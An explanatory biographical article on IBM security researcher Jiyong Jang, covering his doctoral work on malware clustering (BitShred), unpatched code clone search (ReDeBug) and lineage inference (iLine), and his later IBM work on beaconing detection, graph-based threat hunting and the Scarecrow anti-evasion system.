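# Jiyong Jang: from malware research at Carnegie Mellon to AI security at IBM Research

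## Who is Jiyong Jang, and what do public sources record of his career?

Jiyong Jang is a computer security researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He manages a team that works on the security of the AI supply chain, meaning the data, code, models and tools that go into an AI system and the parties that provide them. IBM Research's profile *Jiyong Jang* lists his title as Principal Research Scientist and Manager, AI Supply Chain Security. Before joining IBM, he earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked on ways to sort very large numbers of malicious programs.

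People who read about AI risk usually come across Jang through DeepLocker, demonstration malware that IBM built to study how attackers might use AI. Kirat, Jang and Stoecklin (2018) presented *DeepLocker* at the Black Hat security conference on 9 August 2018, describing how a neural network could keep ransomware hidden inside a harmless application until it reached one particular victim. Most of Jang's other work concerns more ordinary malware, computer networks and software flaws.

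### Samples, families and hashes

A malware sample is one malicious program file. Analysts count two files as separate samples if they differ by even a single byte. A malware family is a group of samples that share much of their code or behaviour, usually because they are variants of one original. There are far more samples than families because attackers automate the variation. *SplitScreen* (Cha, Moraru and colleagues, 2010), which Jang co-wrote at Carnegie Mellon, pointed to simple toolkits that generate hundreds of unique variants without further effort from the attacker.

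Attackers have a good reason to do this, because traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, patterns that identify known malware. If the attacker changes the file, the old signature may stop matching, and the antivirus company has to write another. The security company Symantec created about 600,000 new signatures in 2007 and over 1.6 million in 2008, according to *SplitScreen*. In his 2013 dissertation, *Scaling Software Security Analysis to Millions of Malicious Programs*, Jang cited reports of more than a million new pieces of malware a day. (Signatures and samples are different units, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.) Most of the new samples were automatically generated variants of existing malware, so an analyst who studied each file from scratch would spend nearly all the time on programs that colleagues already understood. Analysts therefore need triage, the sorting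 of incoming samples to decide which ones are new and deserve their attention.

Much of this sorting relies on hash functions. A hash function turns an input of any length, such as a file, into a value of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same value. With a function like MD5, which antivirus products have long used, changing one byte of the file gives a completely different 16-byte value. A computer can quickly check whether a file matches a known one by comparing their hashes, but this misses even trivial variants, because their hashes differ. In ClamAV, the open-source antivirus program that Cha and colleagues studied, 84% of the signatures were MD5 hashes. The other 16% were byte patterns, some with wildcards, and matching those patterns took 95% of the scanning time.

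SplitScreen was an attempt to reduce that overhead, again by hashing. It used a variation on the Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a row of *m* bits, all zero. For each of *n* items, *k* hash functions each pick a position in the row, and the program sets those bits to one. To test a new item, the program hashes it in the same way and checks the resulting positions. If any bit is zero, the item is certainly not in the set. If all are one, it probably is, though other items may have set those bits by coincidence. The chance of such a false alarm is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k, or roughly 0.8% with ten bits per item and seven hash functions.

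In SplitScreen, the items were fragments of malware signatures. The program slid a window along each file, hashed the contents at every position and checked them against the filter. Files with no hits needed no further scanning. For the rest, a second row of bits recorded which entries had produced hits, so the slow exact matching needed only a small part of the signature list. With about 533,000 signatures, the system ran twice as fast as ClamAV and used 55.4 MB of memory, compared with ClamAV's 116 MB. The design helps when few signatures ever match anything. Cha and colleagues had some evidence that few do, since 0.34% of ClamAV's signatures were enough to detect all the malware that passed through their university's email gateways in four months. The share could be different elsewhere.

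Signature matching is a simple form of static analysis, in which an analyst or a program reads code without running it. Static analysis can in principle cover everything in a file, including parts that rarely execute, but malware authors can compress or encrypt a program so that the real code appears only in memory while the program is running. In dynamic analysis, the analyst runs the sample inside a sandbox, an isolated machine, and records which files it changes and which servers it contacts. This can reveal what the hidden code does, but it captures only what happens on that run. Evasive malware behaves harmlessly when it detects that someone is analysing it or that it is not on its target. The profile describes Jang's work on software flaws at IBM as a mix of static and dynamic analysis.

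### From Carnegie Mellon to IBM

*SplitScreen* is also the earliest paper that clearly shows Jang was at Carnegie Mellon, since it prints his university email address. A journal version published the next year, also titled *SplitScreen* (Cha, Moraru and colleagues, 2011), lists him in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and spells his name Ji-Yong. He earned his doctorate in the same department, and the university's record of his dissertation is dated 1 August 2013. The dissertation covers malware triage and the search for unpatched code clones, which are copies of faulty code that remain unfixed after the original program has been fixed.

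Jang's adviser was David Brumley, according to *Jiyong Jang, Ph.D* on Academic Tree, a user-editable site that traces academic lineages. That page alone would be weak evidence, but Jang's publications support it. Brumley co-authored every paper from Jang's Carnegie Mellon years listed in *Jiyong Jang*, his entry in the online computer science bibliography dblp.

No public source gives the date Jang joined IBM, but he had certainly moved by 2015 and very probably by 2014. *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference*, by Jang, Woo and Brumley, still listed all three at Carnegie Mellon in August 2013, as did a Dark Reading news report that month, *Researchers Seek Better Ways To Track Malware's Family Tree*. Authors often keep the affiliation under which they did the work, however, so he may already have moved. From 2014, dblp lists papers with new co-authors, including Marc Stoecklin, who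 later managed his group at IBM, but it gives no affiliations. USENIX's speaker page for a 2015 workshop, *Jiyong Jang, IBM Research*, places him at IBM.

His titles after that come mainly from speaker biographies, only some of which are dated. In August 2018, when he presented DeepLocker, he was a Research Scientist in the Cognitive Cybersecurity Intelligence group, which Stoecklin managed. An undated RSA Conference biography, *Dr. Jiyong Jang*, lists him as Research Scientist and Manager of the Cyber Security Intelligence team. The similar name suggests this was the same group, renamed and under a new manager, but no source confirms this. Another undated page, *Jiyong Jang*, from the security training organisation SANS, lists him as a Principal Research Scientist managing the Cyber Security Intelligence team. The SANS page is probably the more recent of the two, since the rank is higher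 and matches his later title.

Jang had his present title by August 2024, when it appeared on Black Hat's speaker page *Jiyong Jang* for that month's conference. Black Hat's *Dhilung Kirat* shows that Kirat, the third member of the DeepLocker team, was in the same AI Supply Chain Security group by then. Jang may have taken over the group a good deal earlier. No later source gives him a different title, and IBM's profile includes committee work for 2025, so someone at IBM was probably still updating the page around then. The profile doesn't establish what his position was in late 2026.

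### Professional service and patents

From 2021 to 2025, Jang sat on the programme committee of RAID, an international research conference on attacks, intrusions and defences. Programme committees choose which papers a conference accepts, and much of the important work in computer security appears at conferences. IBM Research also lists him on five doctoral dissertation committees between 2017 and 2023, at the University of South Florida, the University of Maryland (twice), Georgia Tech and Columbia. He collaborated with some of these students. Yuping Li of South Florida wrote papers with him on grouping Android malware and comparing program structure, and Bum Jun Kwon of Maryland worked with him on how malware spreads through programs that download other programs. He reviewed for journals from 2009 to 2022.

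Jang has 44 US patents, 42 of them under IBM, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Jiyong Jang*, a third-party list. The latest is from 1 July 2025. The number of separate inventions is smaller. The list shows two patents for identifying malicious web infrastructure, granted a week apart in February 2017, with the same title and inventors. Two more titles appear twice among the 25 most recent grants. Companies often file follow-up applications that claim further aspects of an invention, so 44 is a poor measure of his output.

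The patents give a better picture of what he worked on. Those from 2017 concern malicious websites and beaconing, the regular signals that an infected machine sends to whoever controls it. Two of the three from 2025 concern adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered so that an AI model misjudges them. Patents are granted after the work is done, often years later, so he changed subject earlier than these dates suggest.

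On 8 June 2021, the patent office granted Jang, Kirat and Stoecklin a patent titled "AI-powered cyber data concealment and targeted mission execution". It is likely connected to DeepLocker, because the title fits and the same three people gave the 2018 talk, but neither fact proves it.

A patent office record is better evidence than a third-party count because it names the inventors and the owner directly. *Deactivating evasive malware* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), granted as US patent 11,144,642 on 12 October 2021, describes a system that installs imitation resources on a computer. IBM owns the patent, and its seven inventors include Jang, Kirat and Stoecklin. This confirms that the Jang named in the patents is the same person as the Jang of the Black Hat talk.

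### How far the record can be trusted

Four public biographies of Jang give his job title, but they all appear to draw on IBM's account. The RSA Conference biography is almost word for word the same as IBM's author page *Jiyong Jang*, and Black Hat's 2024 biography repeats the wording of the IBM Research profile. Conferences normally print what a speaker's employer sends them. The first two pages give his earlier title and the other two his present one, so each title is in effect IBM's statement printed twice. The conference biographies therefore add little confirmation, though there's no particular reason to doubt IBM about who manages its own teams.

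The shared text can also be out of date. The RSA biography, from his time with the Cyber Security Intelligence team, describes his current research as detecting advanced threats in complex networks and discovering flaws in applications. The 2024 biography repeats that sentence under his new title. The sentence doesn't mention AI, although he manages an AI security team and his recent papers and patents include AI research.

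The strongest evidence comes from sources that IBM didn't write: Carnegie Mellon's record of his dissertation, the affiliations on his early papers and the 2013 press report. These cover his Carnegie Mellon years well. His papers and patents from IBM show what he worked on there and with whom, but IBM is the only source for his job titles.

dblp's list of his publications includes work by at least two other people. Five entries almost certainly belong to namesakes, and none of them shares a co-author with the security papers. Three, from 2019 to 2021, are about predicting blood pressure and about visual inspection, and all have Sungroh Yoon as a co-author. The other two, from 2022, are about road traffic safety, with Jieun Ko and Cheol Oh. A 2015 paper on network coding, a way of combining data as it travels through a network, is his, although it seems unrelated to his other work. Two patents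 in his name cover the same subject with the same collaborators.

Three older entries, from 2006 and 2007, are harder to attribute and shouldn't count as his without better evidence. They deal with peer-to-peer video streaming, encryption keys for wireless sensors and the performance of virtual machines. None has a co-author in common with his later work, and none of the biographies mentions study or employment before the doctorate. He could still have written them as a student before moving to Carnegie Mellon, and the IBM profile lists a 2009 review for a journal called *Communications Letters*, which would fit an early interest in networks.

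That leaves 39 of the 47 entries in dblp as of September 2024. Several are preprints or journal versions of conference papers, so there are about 32 separate works, counting the dissertation. The list is also incomplete, since it omits the malware clustering study that USENIX links to his 2015 speaker page.

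## How did his doctoral work analyse software at very large scale?

Jang's doctoral research starts from the fact that programmers, malicious or not, copy a great deal of code. In *Scaling Software Security Analysis to Millions of Malicious Programs*, he argued that detecting these copies automatically would help analysts group incoming malware with variants they already understand, leaving fewer files to study, and help developers find known bugs wherever someone has pasted the faulty code. Both jobs involve comparing huge numbers of files, and sophisticated comparison methods are often too slow. Jang mostly chose simpler, much faster comparisons, then measured how much less accurate they were.

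### BitShred: sorting malware by similarity

*BitShred* (2011), by Jang, Brumley and Shobha Venkataraman, describes a system for clustering malware, or grouping samples by similarity without predefined labels. An analyst can then study a few samples from each group, and new kinds of malware stand out because they don't fit any existing group.

The system first extracts features from each sample. A feature is a property that a sample has or lacks, such as a short code fragment or an action that someone observed in a sandbox. One program can have many thousands of them. BitShred measures how alike two samples are by their Jaccard similarity, the number of features they share divided by the number that either has:

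J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two samples have four features each and share three. There are five different features in total, so the similarity is 3/5.

This is easy to calculate for one pair, but 1,000 samples make 499,500 pairs, and 131,072 samples make about 8.6 billion. Each exact comparison is also fairly slow because the computer has to look up features one by one in a large data structure scattered around its memory.

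BitShred avoids this with feature hashing. Each sample gets a fingerprint, a string of *m* bits that are all zero at first. A hash function assigns each feature to one position in the string, and the program sets that bit to one. To compare two samples, it counts the positions where both fingerprints have a one and divides by the number where at least one of them does:

J ≈ S(a AND b) / S(a OR b)

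Here *a* and *b* are the fingerprints, and S counts the 1 bits. Processors can do these operations on many bits at once, so the comparison is very fast.

The result is an estimate, because two features can land on the same bit. If this happens to the two unshared features in the example, both samples have the same four bits set and their estimated similarity rises from 3/5 to 1. Collisions can also lower the estimate. If two of the shared features land on the same bit, the samples share only two bits out of four, and the estimate falls to 1/2. Longer fingerprints make collisions less likely. With 32 KB, or 262,144 bits, the chance that two given features collide is about 1 in 262,144. Real samples have far more than four features, so some collisions are likely, but each one has much less effect.

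A fingerprint resembles the Bloom filter in SplitScreen, Jang's earlier malware scanner, but uses one hash function where a Bloom filter normally uses several. The extra functions make false alarms rarer in a Bloom filter because each one then requires several coincidences at once. With ten bits per item, using one function instead of seven would raise the false alarm rate from 0.8% to about 9.5%.

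Extra hash functions make similarity estimates less accurate because they set more bits in each fingerprint, so unrelated samples overlap more often by chance. For example, suppose two samples have 8,192 features each and share none, so their true similarity is zero. With 32 KB fingerprints and hashing that spreads features evenly, the expected estimate is about 0.016 with one function and about 0.047 with three. *ReDeBug* (Jang, Agrawal and Brumley, 2012), a later paper on copied bugs, used the same single-function method and reported that its estimates could be within 99.99% of the true similarity with suitable settings.

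BitShred then builds groups by merging pairs of samples whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. These groups show an analyst which samples belong together but not which features they share, so the system also uses co-clustering, which groups samples and features at the same time. In a table with a row for each sample and a column for each bit of the fingerprint, co-clustering rearranges the rows and columns so that the 1s gather into dense blocks. Each block shows a set of samples and the features they have in common. Some blocks may cover nearly all the malware, for example because many programs include the same standard code. Others may be specific to one family, and these are more useful to an analyst who wants to know what distinguishes that family.

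Comparing 1,000 samples exactly took over four hours, while comparing them with 32 KB fingerprints took 24 seconds, roughly 600 times faster. The paper's headline figure, a 2,365-fold speedup, comes from a 6-second run that used 8 KB fingerprints and winnowing, a technique that keeps only a selection of each sample's features. Part of that speedup therefore comes from discarding data, and it is measured against exact comparison. Jang wrote in his dissertation abstract that his malware techniques were "an order of magnitude faster than previous systems", which is a better guide to how much they improved on other researchers' work.

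In a test on 131,072 samples, BitShred achieved a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.922. High precision means that each cluster contains mostly one family, and high recall means that each family ends up mostly in one cluster. On a 64-node computer cluster, the system could handle 1.9 million samples a day, more than the roughly one million new samples a day that Jang cited in his dissertation. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so clustering a whole archive would take far more work than clustering one day's samples.

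The accuracy figures, including the score of 0.942, measure how closely BitShred's grouping of samples into families matched antivirus labels. Antivirus companies often disagree about family names and sometimes get them wrong, so some of BitShred's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

Packing, the compression or encryption that hides a program's real code, is a more serious problem. If BitShred takes its features from the packed file, it may group unrelated malware that happens to use the same packing tool. Analysts have to unpack the samples first, or run them and use their behaviour instead. The key to BitShred's hash function must also stay secret, because an attacker who knew it could work out where each feature lands in the fingerprint and add junk features to distort the result.

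Machine learning researchers had already developed feature hashing. Another malware clustering system, *MutantX-S* (2013), also used it, with short sequences of processor instructions as features. In a test on more than 100,000 samples, it grouped over 80% correctly within two hours. This is some independent evidence that the approach works, although the two systems' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

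### ReDeBug: finding bugs that developers had already fixed

Ordinary programmers copy code too, along with its bugs. In August 2009, the developers of Expat, a widely used program for reading XML files, fixed a bug that let an attacker crash it. The fix replaced "not equal to" with "less than" in one comparison. Jang and colleagues later found the old code in 386 other places across Debian and Ubuntu, two free operating systems based on Linux, and SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects. Unpatched code clones like these help attackers, who can learn about a flaw from the published patch and then look for programs that still have it.

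ReDeBug searches for these copies using the patch. A patch normally lists the lines the developer removed, the lines they added, and three unchanged lines on either side. ReDeBug drops the added lines, which leaves a piece of the program as it was before the fix. The unchanged lines matter because many fixes only add a safety check, so there is no faulty line to search for. In an unpatched copy, the lines before and after the missing check are still next to each other, and ReDeBug can look for that sequence.

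The program then simplifies the text by removing comments and extra spaces and changing capitals to lower case. In some languages, including C and Java, it also removes curly braces. It slides a window of four lines over the result and hashes the contents at each position. ReDeBug processes every source file in the collection the same way and adds the file's windows to a Bloom filter. If the filter contains every window from the old code, ReDeBug compares the actual text to rule out a false match. This last check removed only 53 of the 15,599 initial matches.

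ReDeBug measures containment, the share of the old code's windows that appear in the file. Jaccard similarity would be a poor choice here because the old code may be ten lines long and the file ten thousand, so even a file that contained all ten lines would score close to zero. In the main tests, Jang and colleagues required 100% containment.

Other researchers had built more sophisticated tools that analyse a program's grammatical structure and can recognise a copy even if someone has renamed its variables. ReDeBug can't do this, but it works with almost any programming language and doesn't fail when it meets code it can't parse. Jang and colleagues compared it with one of those tools, Deckard, on 28 files containing security bugs. ReDeBug found 180 real copies and missed 15, with no false matches. Deckard found 96, missed 99 (38 of them because it couldn't parse the code) and reported 183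 false matches.

Their main search covered 2.18 billion lines of code from the Linux kernel, C and C++ projects on SourceForge, and two releases each of Debian and Ubuntu. Using 376 security patches, they found 15,546 unpatched code clones, about two-thirds of them on SourceForge. Twenty-one were copies of code that its original developers had fixed in 2001. Patches issued before 2011 matched 1,838 clones in the older Debian and Ubuntu releases, and 1,379 of those were still in the newer releases.

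In the abstract of his dissertation, Jang described these finds as "over 15,000 latent security vulnerabilities". The number an attacker could exploit is almost certainly much lower, because the total counts a clone again if it appears in more than one release, and some clones are in dead code, which never becomes part of the finished program. When Jang and colleagues checked 1,354 clones from Debian packages, only 831 were in code that the packages used. Even a clone in live code may be harmless, because a developer may have fixed the bug in a different way. In the chat server ircd-ratbox, for example, ReDeBug flagged a flaw that the maintainer had already dealt with by adding a check elsewhere.

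Jang and colleagues reported 1,532 clones to Debian's security team and developers, who confirmed 145 real bugs by replying or issuing a patch. The others weren't necessarily false alarms, since the developers may not have investigated them all. Finding 145 confirmed bugs is a good result for a tool that only searches for old text, and they included flaws in important software such as PHP and the Apache web server.

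### How long did the search take?

Jang's publications give very different times for searching the 2.1 billion lines. According to the dissertation abstract, ReDeBug took three hours on a single machine. But according to the 2012 paper, indexing, the step that builds the Bloom filters, ran at about 700,000 lines a minute, so indexing the whole collection would take about 52 hours. The paper's other figures support this, with 23.3 hours for SourceForge alone and about six hours each for the older Debian and Ubuntu releases. Once the index existed, checking all the patches took less than eight minutes.

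The three-hour figure most likely comes from a later version of the program. In a December 2012 article for *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, Jang, Woo and Brumley introduced a publicly available Python version. They reported that it scanned the same collection in less than three hours on a machine with a similar processor. They didn't explain why it was so much faster. It may be because the earlier version compressed its Bloom filters and stored them on disk for later searches, while the article describes the new version building a filter for each file and checking it immediately.

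Outside tests came closer to the earlier speed. In *VUDDY* (2017), Kim, Woo and colleagues presented a rival tool from Korea University and ran ReDeBug on a billion lines of code, which took 27 hours, or about 620,000 lines a minute. (This Woo is Seunghoon Woo, not Jang's co-author Maverick Woo.) The settings they listed match the defaults of the Python version, so they probably used that one. Their machine had a slower processor and an ordinary hard disk, and they seem to have used many more patches, so their result doesn't disprove the three-hour claim, but it suggests that most users shouldn't expect that speed.

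Kim and colleagues also criticised ReDeBug's accuracy. They tested both tools on about 15 million lines of Android phone software. ReDeBug produced 2,090 reports, but 1,845 were duplicates, mostly because several patches could point to the same piece of code. They judged 43 of the remaining 245 (17.6%) to be false. Some came from patches that changed only a comment or another detail with no bearing on security. In another case, the developer had fixed a bug by moving a line from just after a closing brace to just before it. ReDeBug removes braces, so the fixed code looked the same as the faulty code.

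VUDDY compares whole functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. It replaces variable names and data types with standard placeholders so that it can recognise copies in which someone has changed the names. In the Android test, it reported 206 clones with no false positives and took 17 minutes, compared with 28 minutes for ReDeBug.

In the Android test, ReDeBug found 202 real clones, nearly as many as VUDDY, including 21 that VUDDY missed. VUDDY matches whole functions, so it can miss a flaw if someone has edited an unrelated line nearby, while ReDeBug compares only the lines around the fix. VUDDY found 25 clones that ReDeBug missed, usually because names or types had changed. A developer who wanted to find as many as possible would do best to run both. Kim and colleagues were testing their own tool, VUDDY, against a competitor, and this is only one test.

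### iLine: putting versions in order

Jang's last major project at Carnegie Mellon was iLine, which he and colleagues presented in 2013. It was designed to analyse the code of related malware samples and work out the order in which they were written. Clustering shows which samples are related, but not which came first. An analyst who knows the order can see how a family developed and start with the original. The order in which antivirus companies catch samples isn't a reliable guide, because they may find a later version first.

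iLine first picks the smallest or least complex program as the likely root, or first version, because software usually grows as developers add to it. It then looks for the version most similar to the root, then the one most similar to that, and so on. The basic measure of distance is the number of features that one version has and the other lacks. As in BitShred, feature hashing makes this quick to calculate.

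A distance of this kind is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two programs came first. Jang and colleagues also tried a version that counts two points for each feature removed and one for each feature added. Suppose one program has features 1, 2 and 3, and another has 1, 2, 4 and 5. Going from the first to the second means removing one feature and adding two, for a total of four points. The reverse means removing two and adding one, for a total of five. The first program is therefore more likely to be the ancestor.

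This works if each version replaces the previous one. Larger projects often split into branches that developers work on separately and later merge. For these, iLine uses a second method, which lets a new version attach to any earlier one. If the new version has features that its parent lacks but another earlier version has, iLine adds that earlier version as a second parent.

Jang and colleagues tested iLine on 1,777 versions of ordinary programs and 114 malware samples whose history was known. The malware came from Cyber Genome, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The mean accuracy given in the abstract, over 84% for ordinary software and over 72% for malware, is for histories with branches. For simple sequences, accuracy was 95.8% for ordinary software and 97.8% for malware. The malware tests were small, with 84 samples in the simple sequences, which appears to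 leave only 30 for the branching histories.

Dark Reading reported that a wrong guess about the root can nearly halve the accuracy of the family tree. In the same article, Joe Stewart, then director of malware research at Dell SecureWorks, warned against reading too much into similar code. Two programs may resemble each other because their authors worked together, because one copied the other, or because both used the same library. Still, Stewart thought the technique could lead analysts to connections they would otherwise miss.

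Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Lineage in the Wild*, called iLine the state of the art but raised a practical objection. iLine has separate methods for simple and branching histories, so the user has to know how the software was developed before choosing one. With real malware, nobody outside the group that wrote it is likely to know this. Jang and colleagues had said that iLine needed no prior information about the data, and it could guess the root itself, but the user still had to choose the method.

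Ul Haq and colleagues also pointed out that iLine treats every sample as a separate version. Malware authors often pack the same version many times to produce files that look different, so a family tree with one entry per sample can show far more versions than exist. Ul Haq and colleagues unpacked 1,354 samples of the Sytro family, compared the code inside, and found only six versions. Their method doesn't require information about how the software was developed. It averaged 95% accuracy on 13 open-source programs, which they reported was better than iLine. They couldn't measure its accuracy on real malware the same way because the true history of those families isn't known.

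## What did he work on at IBM, and with whom?

Jang had mostly compared files at Carnegie Mellon, but at IBM he joined researchers who looked for evidence of attacks in the traffic and system logs of company networks. Three of the four publications dblp lists for him from 2014 are on this subject. One is about analysing several kinds of network data as they arrive, and two are about scoring how much risk each machine on a network carries. Later he also worked on hardening software, which means finding its flaws before attackers do or limiting what attackers can do with them.

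Jang was first author of the papers on BitShred, ReDeBug and iLine, but he isn't listed first on any of his 32 dblp entries from 2014 to 2024. Computer scientists usually list the person who did most of the work first, so other people probably led the later projects day to day. But author order doesn't show who had which idea, and Jang was managing a team for some of this time.

### Colleagues

These are some of his most frequent co-authors at IBM, according to dblp as of 23 September 2024. A preprint and its conference version count as two publications. The table omits Kevin Eykholt, Taesung Lee, Ian Molloy, Teryl Taylor and Reiner Sailer, who each have five joint publications with him, as many as Shu and Araujo.

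| Co-author | Joint publications | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Xin Hu | 15 | 2014–2018 |
| Marc Ph. Stoecklin | 14 | 2014–2020 |
| Ting Wang | 12 | 2014–2016 |
| Douglas Schales | 10 | 2014–2024 |
| Dhilung Kirat | 6 | 2016–2024 |
| Xiaokui Shu | 5 | 2018–2023 |
| Frederico Araujo | 5 | 2018–2024 |

Stoecklin, Hu and Wang co-wrote all six of Jang's publications from 2016, on subjects including malicious websites and hidden communication channels. Stoecklin managed Jang's group in 2018. Shu and Araujo first appear among Jang's collaborators that year, on a project about hunting for intruders. Schales worked with Jang throughout.

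Kirat received his doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2015 and specialises in malware analysis. According to his IBM author page, he led the research behind DeepLocker and Watson for Cyber Security, an IBM system for security analysts. He and Jang have six joint publications on dblp, but that count understates how much they worked together because dblp leaves out patents and talks, such as the one on DeepLocker.

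### More malware clustering

Jang kept working on his doctoral subject for a time. His 2015 USENIX speaker page links to a presentation called "Experimental Study of Fuzzy Hashing in Malware Clustering Analysis". Unlike MD5, a fuzzy hash function gives similar values for similar files, so an analyst can compare the short hashes instead of the files themselves, much as with BitShred's fingerprints.

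In 2017, Yuping Li, Jang, Hu and Xinming Ou published a paper on clustering Android malware by its payload, the part of the program that does the harm. Android attackers often take a popular app, add malicious code and republish it. If an analyst compares whole apps, two unrelated attackers who modified the same game will appear to have written the same malware. One attacker's code may also look like two malware families if hidden in a game and in a torch app. Isolating the payload avoids both mistakes. Li, then a doctoral student, was first author and Jang second.

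### BAYWATCH: finding infected machines by their rhythm

*BAYWATCH* (2016) describes a way to find infected machines in large company networks by detecting beaconing, the regular signals that malware sends to its controller. Hu was the first author and Jang the second, followed by Stoecklin, Wang, Schales, Kirat and Josyula Rao.

A single beacon can look like any other visit to a website. Hu and colleagues pointed out that finding the pattern takes long-term analysis of when machines communicate. Malware that contacts its operator's server once a day makes only about 30 connections in a month, among perhaps millions from the same office. Even regular contact doesn't prove infection, because many harmless programs check for email or updates on a schedule.

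In a master's thesis about BAYWATCH, Nikkhah Nasab describes a way to detect such a rhythm that combines two standard tools from signal processing. Suppose an analyst counts the connections from one machine to one server in each second, giving a series x₀, x₁, … of length N. The Fourier transform measures how strongly the series repeats k times over the whole period:

P(k) = |Σ xₜ e^(−2πikt/N)|²

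Autocorrelation measures how well the series matches a copy of itself shifted by d seconds:

A(d) = Σ xₜ xₜ₊d

The Fourier transform and autocorrelation each correct a weakness in the other. If the malware connects exactly every 60 seconds, the Fourier transform has peaks at 60 seconds and at fractions of it, such as 30 and 20 seconds. Autocorrelation has peaks at 60 seconds and its multiples, such as 120 and 180 seconds, so only the 60-second peak appears in both.

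Some peaks arise by chance, so the program also shuffles the series and repeats the calculation. Shuffling keeps the number of connections but scrambles their timing. The program keeps a peak from the real data only if it is higher than the peaks in the shuffled versions.

Attackers can make the timing less regular by adding a random delay, called jitter, to each connection. Nikkhah Nasab generated test data with beacons every 10 to 300 seconds and jitter of 2 to 150 seconds. At the upper end of the jitter range, the delay can be longer than the interval between beacons, which leaves very little regular pattern to detect.

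Daihes, Tzaban and colleagues (2020) compared their system, *MORTON*, with two existing methods, including BAYWATCH. MORTON looks for machines that regularly look up the addresses of disreputable websites, and it classifies what it finds with a neural network. Its accuracy on synthetic data was comparable to that of the older methods. This is a good sign for BAYWATCH after four years, especially since Daihes and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own system was better. However, synthetic traffic is usually tidier than traffic on a real network.

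### Threat Intelligence Computing: searching a graph for intruders

After finding an infected machine, an analyst still has to work out how the attacker got in, what they took and where they went next. In threat hunting, the analyst guesses what an attacker might have done, looks for evidence and revises the guess. The evidence is usually scattered across logs in different formats, and existing tools made it hard to follow a new line of enquiry quickly.

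Shu, Araujo and colleagues (2018), in *Threat Intelligence Computing*, proposed putting all of it into one graph. The graph's points, or entities, are things such as files, network connections and processes (running programs). The links between them are events, such as a process reading a file or starting another process. Jang was fifth of the seven authors, after Shu, Araujo, Schales and Stoecklin.

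Formally, an entity is ⟨θ, ψ, ψ′⟩, where θ identifies it and ψ and ψ′ are its start and end times. An event is ⟨en, en′, ψ⟩, meaning that information passed from entity en to entity en′ at time ψ. Analysts can label either, for example to mark a file as sensitive or a program as untrusted.

Many questions about an attack then become searches for a path. To look for a data leak, the computer starts at the sensitive files and checks whether any chain of events leads to a network connection. The events must be in the right order, because data a program sent at 2 pm can't have come from a secret file it didn't read until 3 pm.

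Shu and colleagues designed a programming language, τ-calculus, for writing these searches. The analyst describes a pattern, such as a sensitive file connected to the network within ten steps, and the system works out how to find it. Analysts can reuse patterns inside larger ones. The data is stored in FCCE, a system that Schales, Hu, Jang and others had presented in 2015.

The main test was a two-week competition in 2017 run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. A team of attackers used tools the defenders hadn't seen to break into computers running Windows, Linux, Android and FreeBSD. Other research teams monitored the machines and sent IBM tens of millions of records a day. IBM trained two research scientists in τ-calculus to hunt for the attacks.

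On the FreeBSD machine, one of the hunters noticed that someone had opened the system's list of users in a text editor and then saved a file called passwd.txt. Nothing happened to the file for several hours, but the hunter kept watching it. The next day, a forward search from passwd.txt led to fcgiwrap, a program that runs scripts for a web server. An attacker was using a faulty download script to steal files.

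IBM's automatic leak detector had missed this theft because the monitoring data lacked part of the link between fcgiwrap and the web server. The hunter recognised the program's name, filled in the gap, and then found that the attacker had taken several other files the same way. Shu and colleagues acknowledged that incomplete data is a problem for any method of this kind.

People also had to rule out false alarms. A short τ-calculus program for Windows found 17 cases of one process injecting code into another. The hunters excluded programs they knew to be harmless, and the attackers later confirmed three of the cases as theirs. On Linux, the hunters saw a supposed text editor called tedit contact an outside server and collect details about the machine, and they confirmed in less than half an hour that it was malicious.

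IBM led the competition, detecting 67.5% of the "attack campaign plots". The attackers calculated this score from several checkpoints in each campaign, so it doesn't mean that IBM caught 67.5% of the attacks. The score also depended on the quality of the other teams' monitoring, as Shu and colleagues noted. The result shows that skilled people could use the system to follow real intrusions, but not how much τ-calculus contributed to their success. Ordinary security staff might do less well than two research scientists.

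The system was fast enough for an analyst to try out ideas one after another. It retrieved an hour of activity from one machine, about 100,000 events, in 0.47 seconds on average. Searches for scattered items were much less efficient. Fetching 128 of them took about the same time, because the system also had to load 1.2 million unrequested items.

Jang and Shu's later papers on the subject include RAPID (2022), about deciding which security alerts to investigate first, and EdgeTorrent (2023), about using graphs that change over time to detect intrusions as they happen.

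### Scarecrow: making ordinary computers look like sandboxes

Evasive malware behaves harmlessly in a sandbox, so analysts usually try to make their sandboxes look more like ordinary computers. *Scarecrow* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) instead makes ordinary computers look like sandboxes, so that the malware will shut itself down. Jialong Zhang was first author and Jang third of seven.

The ransomware WannaCry used a simple check of this kind. Its original version tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. This may have been a test for sandboxes, some of which answer every request.

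Scarecrow puts many false signs of a sandbox on a computer. IBM's patent on deactivating evasive malware lists the same seven people as inventors. In it, Gu and colleagues describe software that takes the false signs from a database one at a time. If a sign is something fixed, such as a file, the software installs it if the computer doesn't already have it.

In tests on real malware, Scarecrow deactivated 89.56% of evasive samples and also worked against variants of WannaCry and another ransomware family, Locky. It had little or no effect on the most common legitimate programs. The percentage covers only malware that checks its surroundings, so Scarecrow would stop a smaller share of all malware.

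An attacker could respond by removing the checks, but the malware would then reveal its behaviour in any sandbox. This trade-off is the best argument for Scarecrow. A cleverer attacker might look for signs of Scarecrow itself, so Zhang and colleagues tested tools that identify analysis machines. The tools couldn't tell an ordinary computer from an analysis machine when both ran Scarecrow, which helps only if analysts install it too.

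It would probably do little against malware like DeepLocker, which waits for one particular victim, because fake signs of a sandbox don't change who is using the computer.

### Hardening software

Two of Jang's 2024 papers concern the kernel, the core of an operating system. SyzGen++ is about testing kernel drivers, the code that lets the kernel communicate with devices such as cameras and printers. A flaw in a driver can give an attacker control of the whole machine. Testers look for flaws by fuzzing, or giving a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail.

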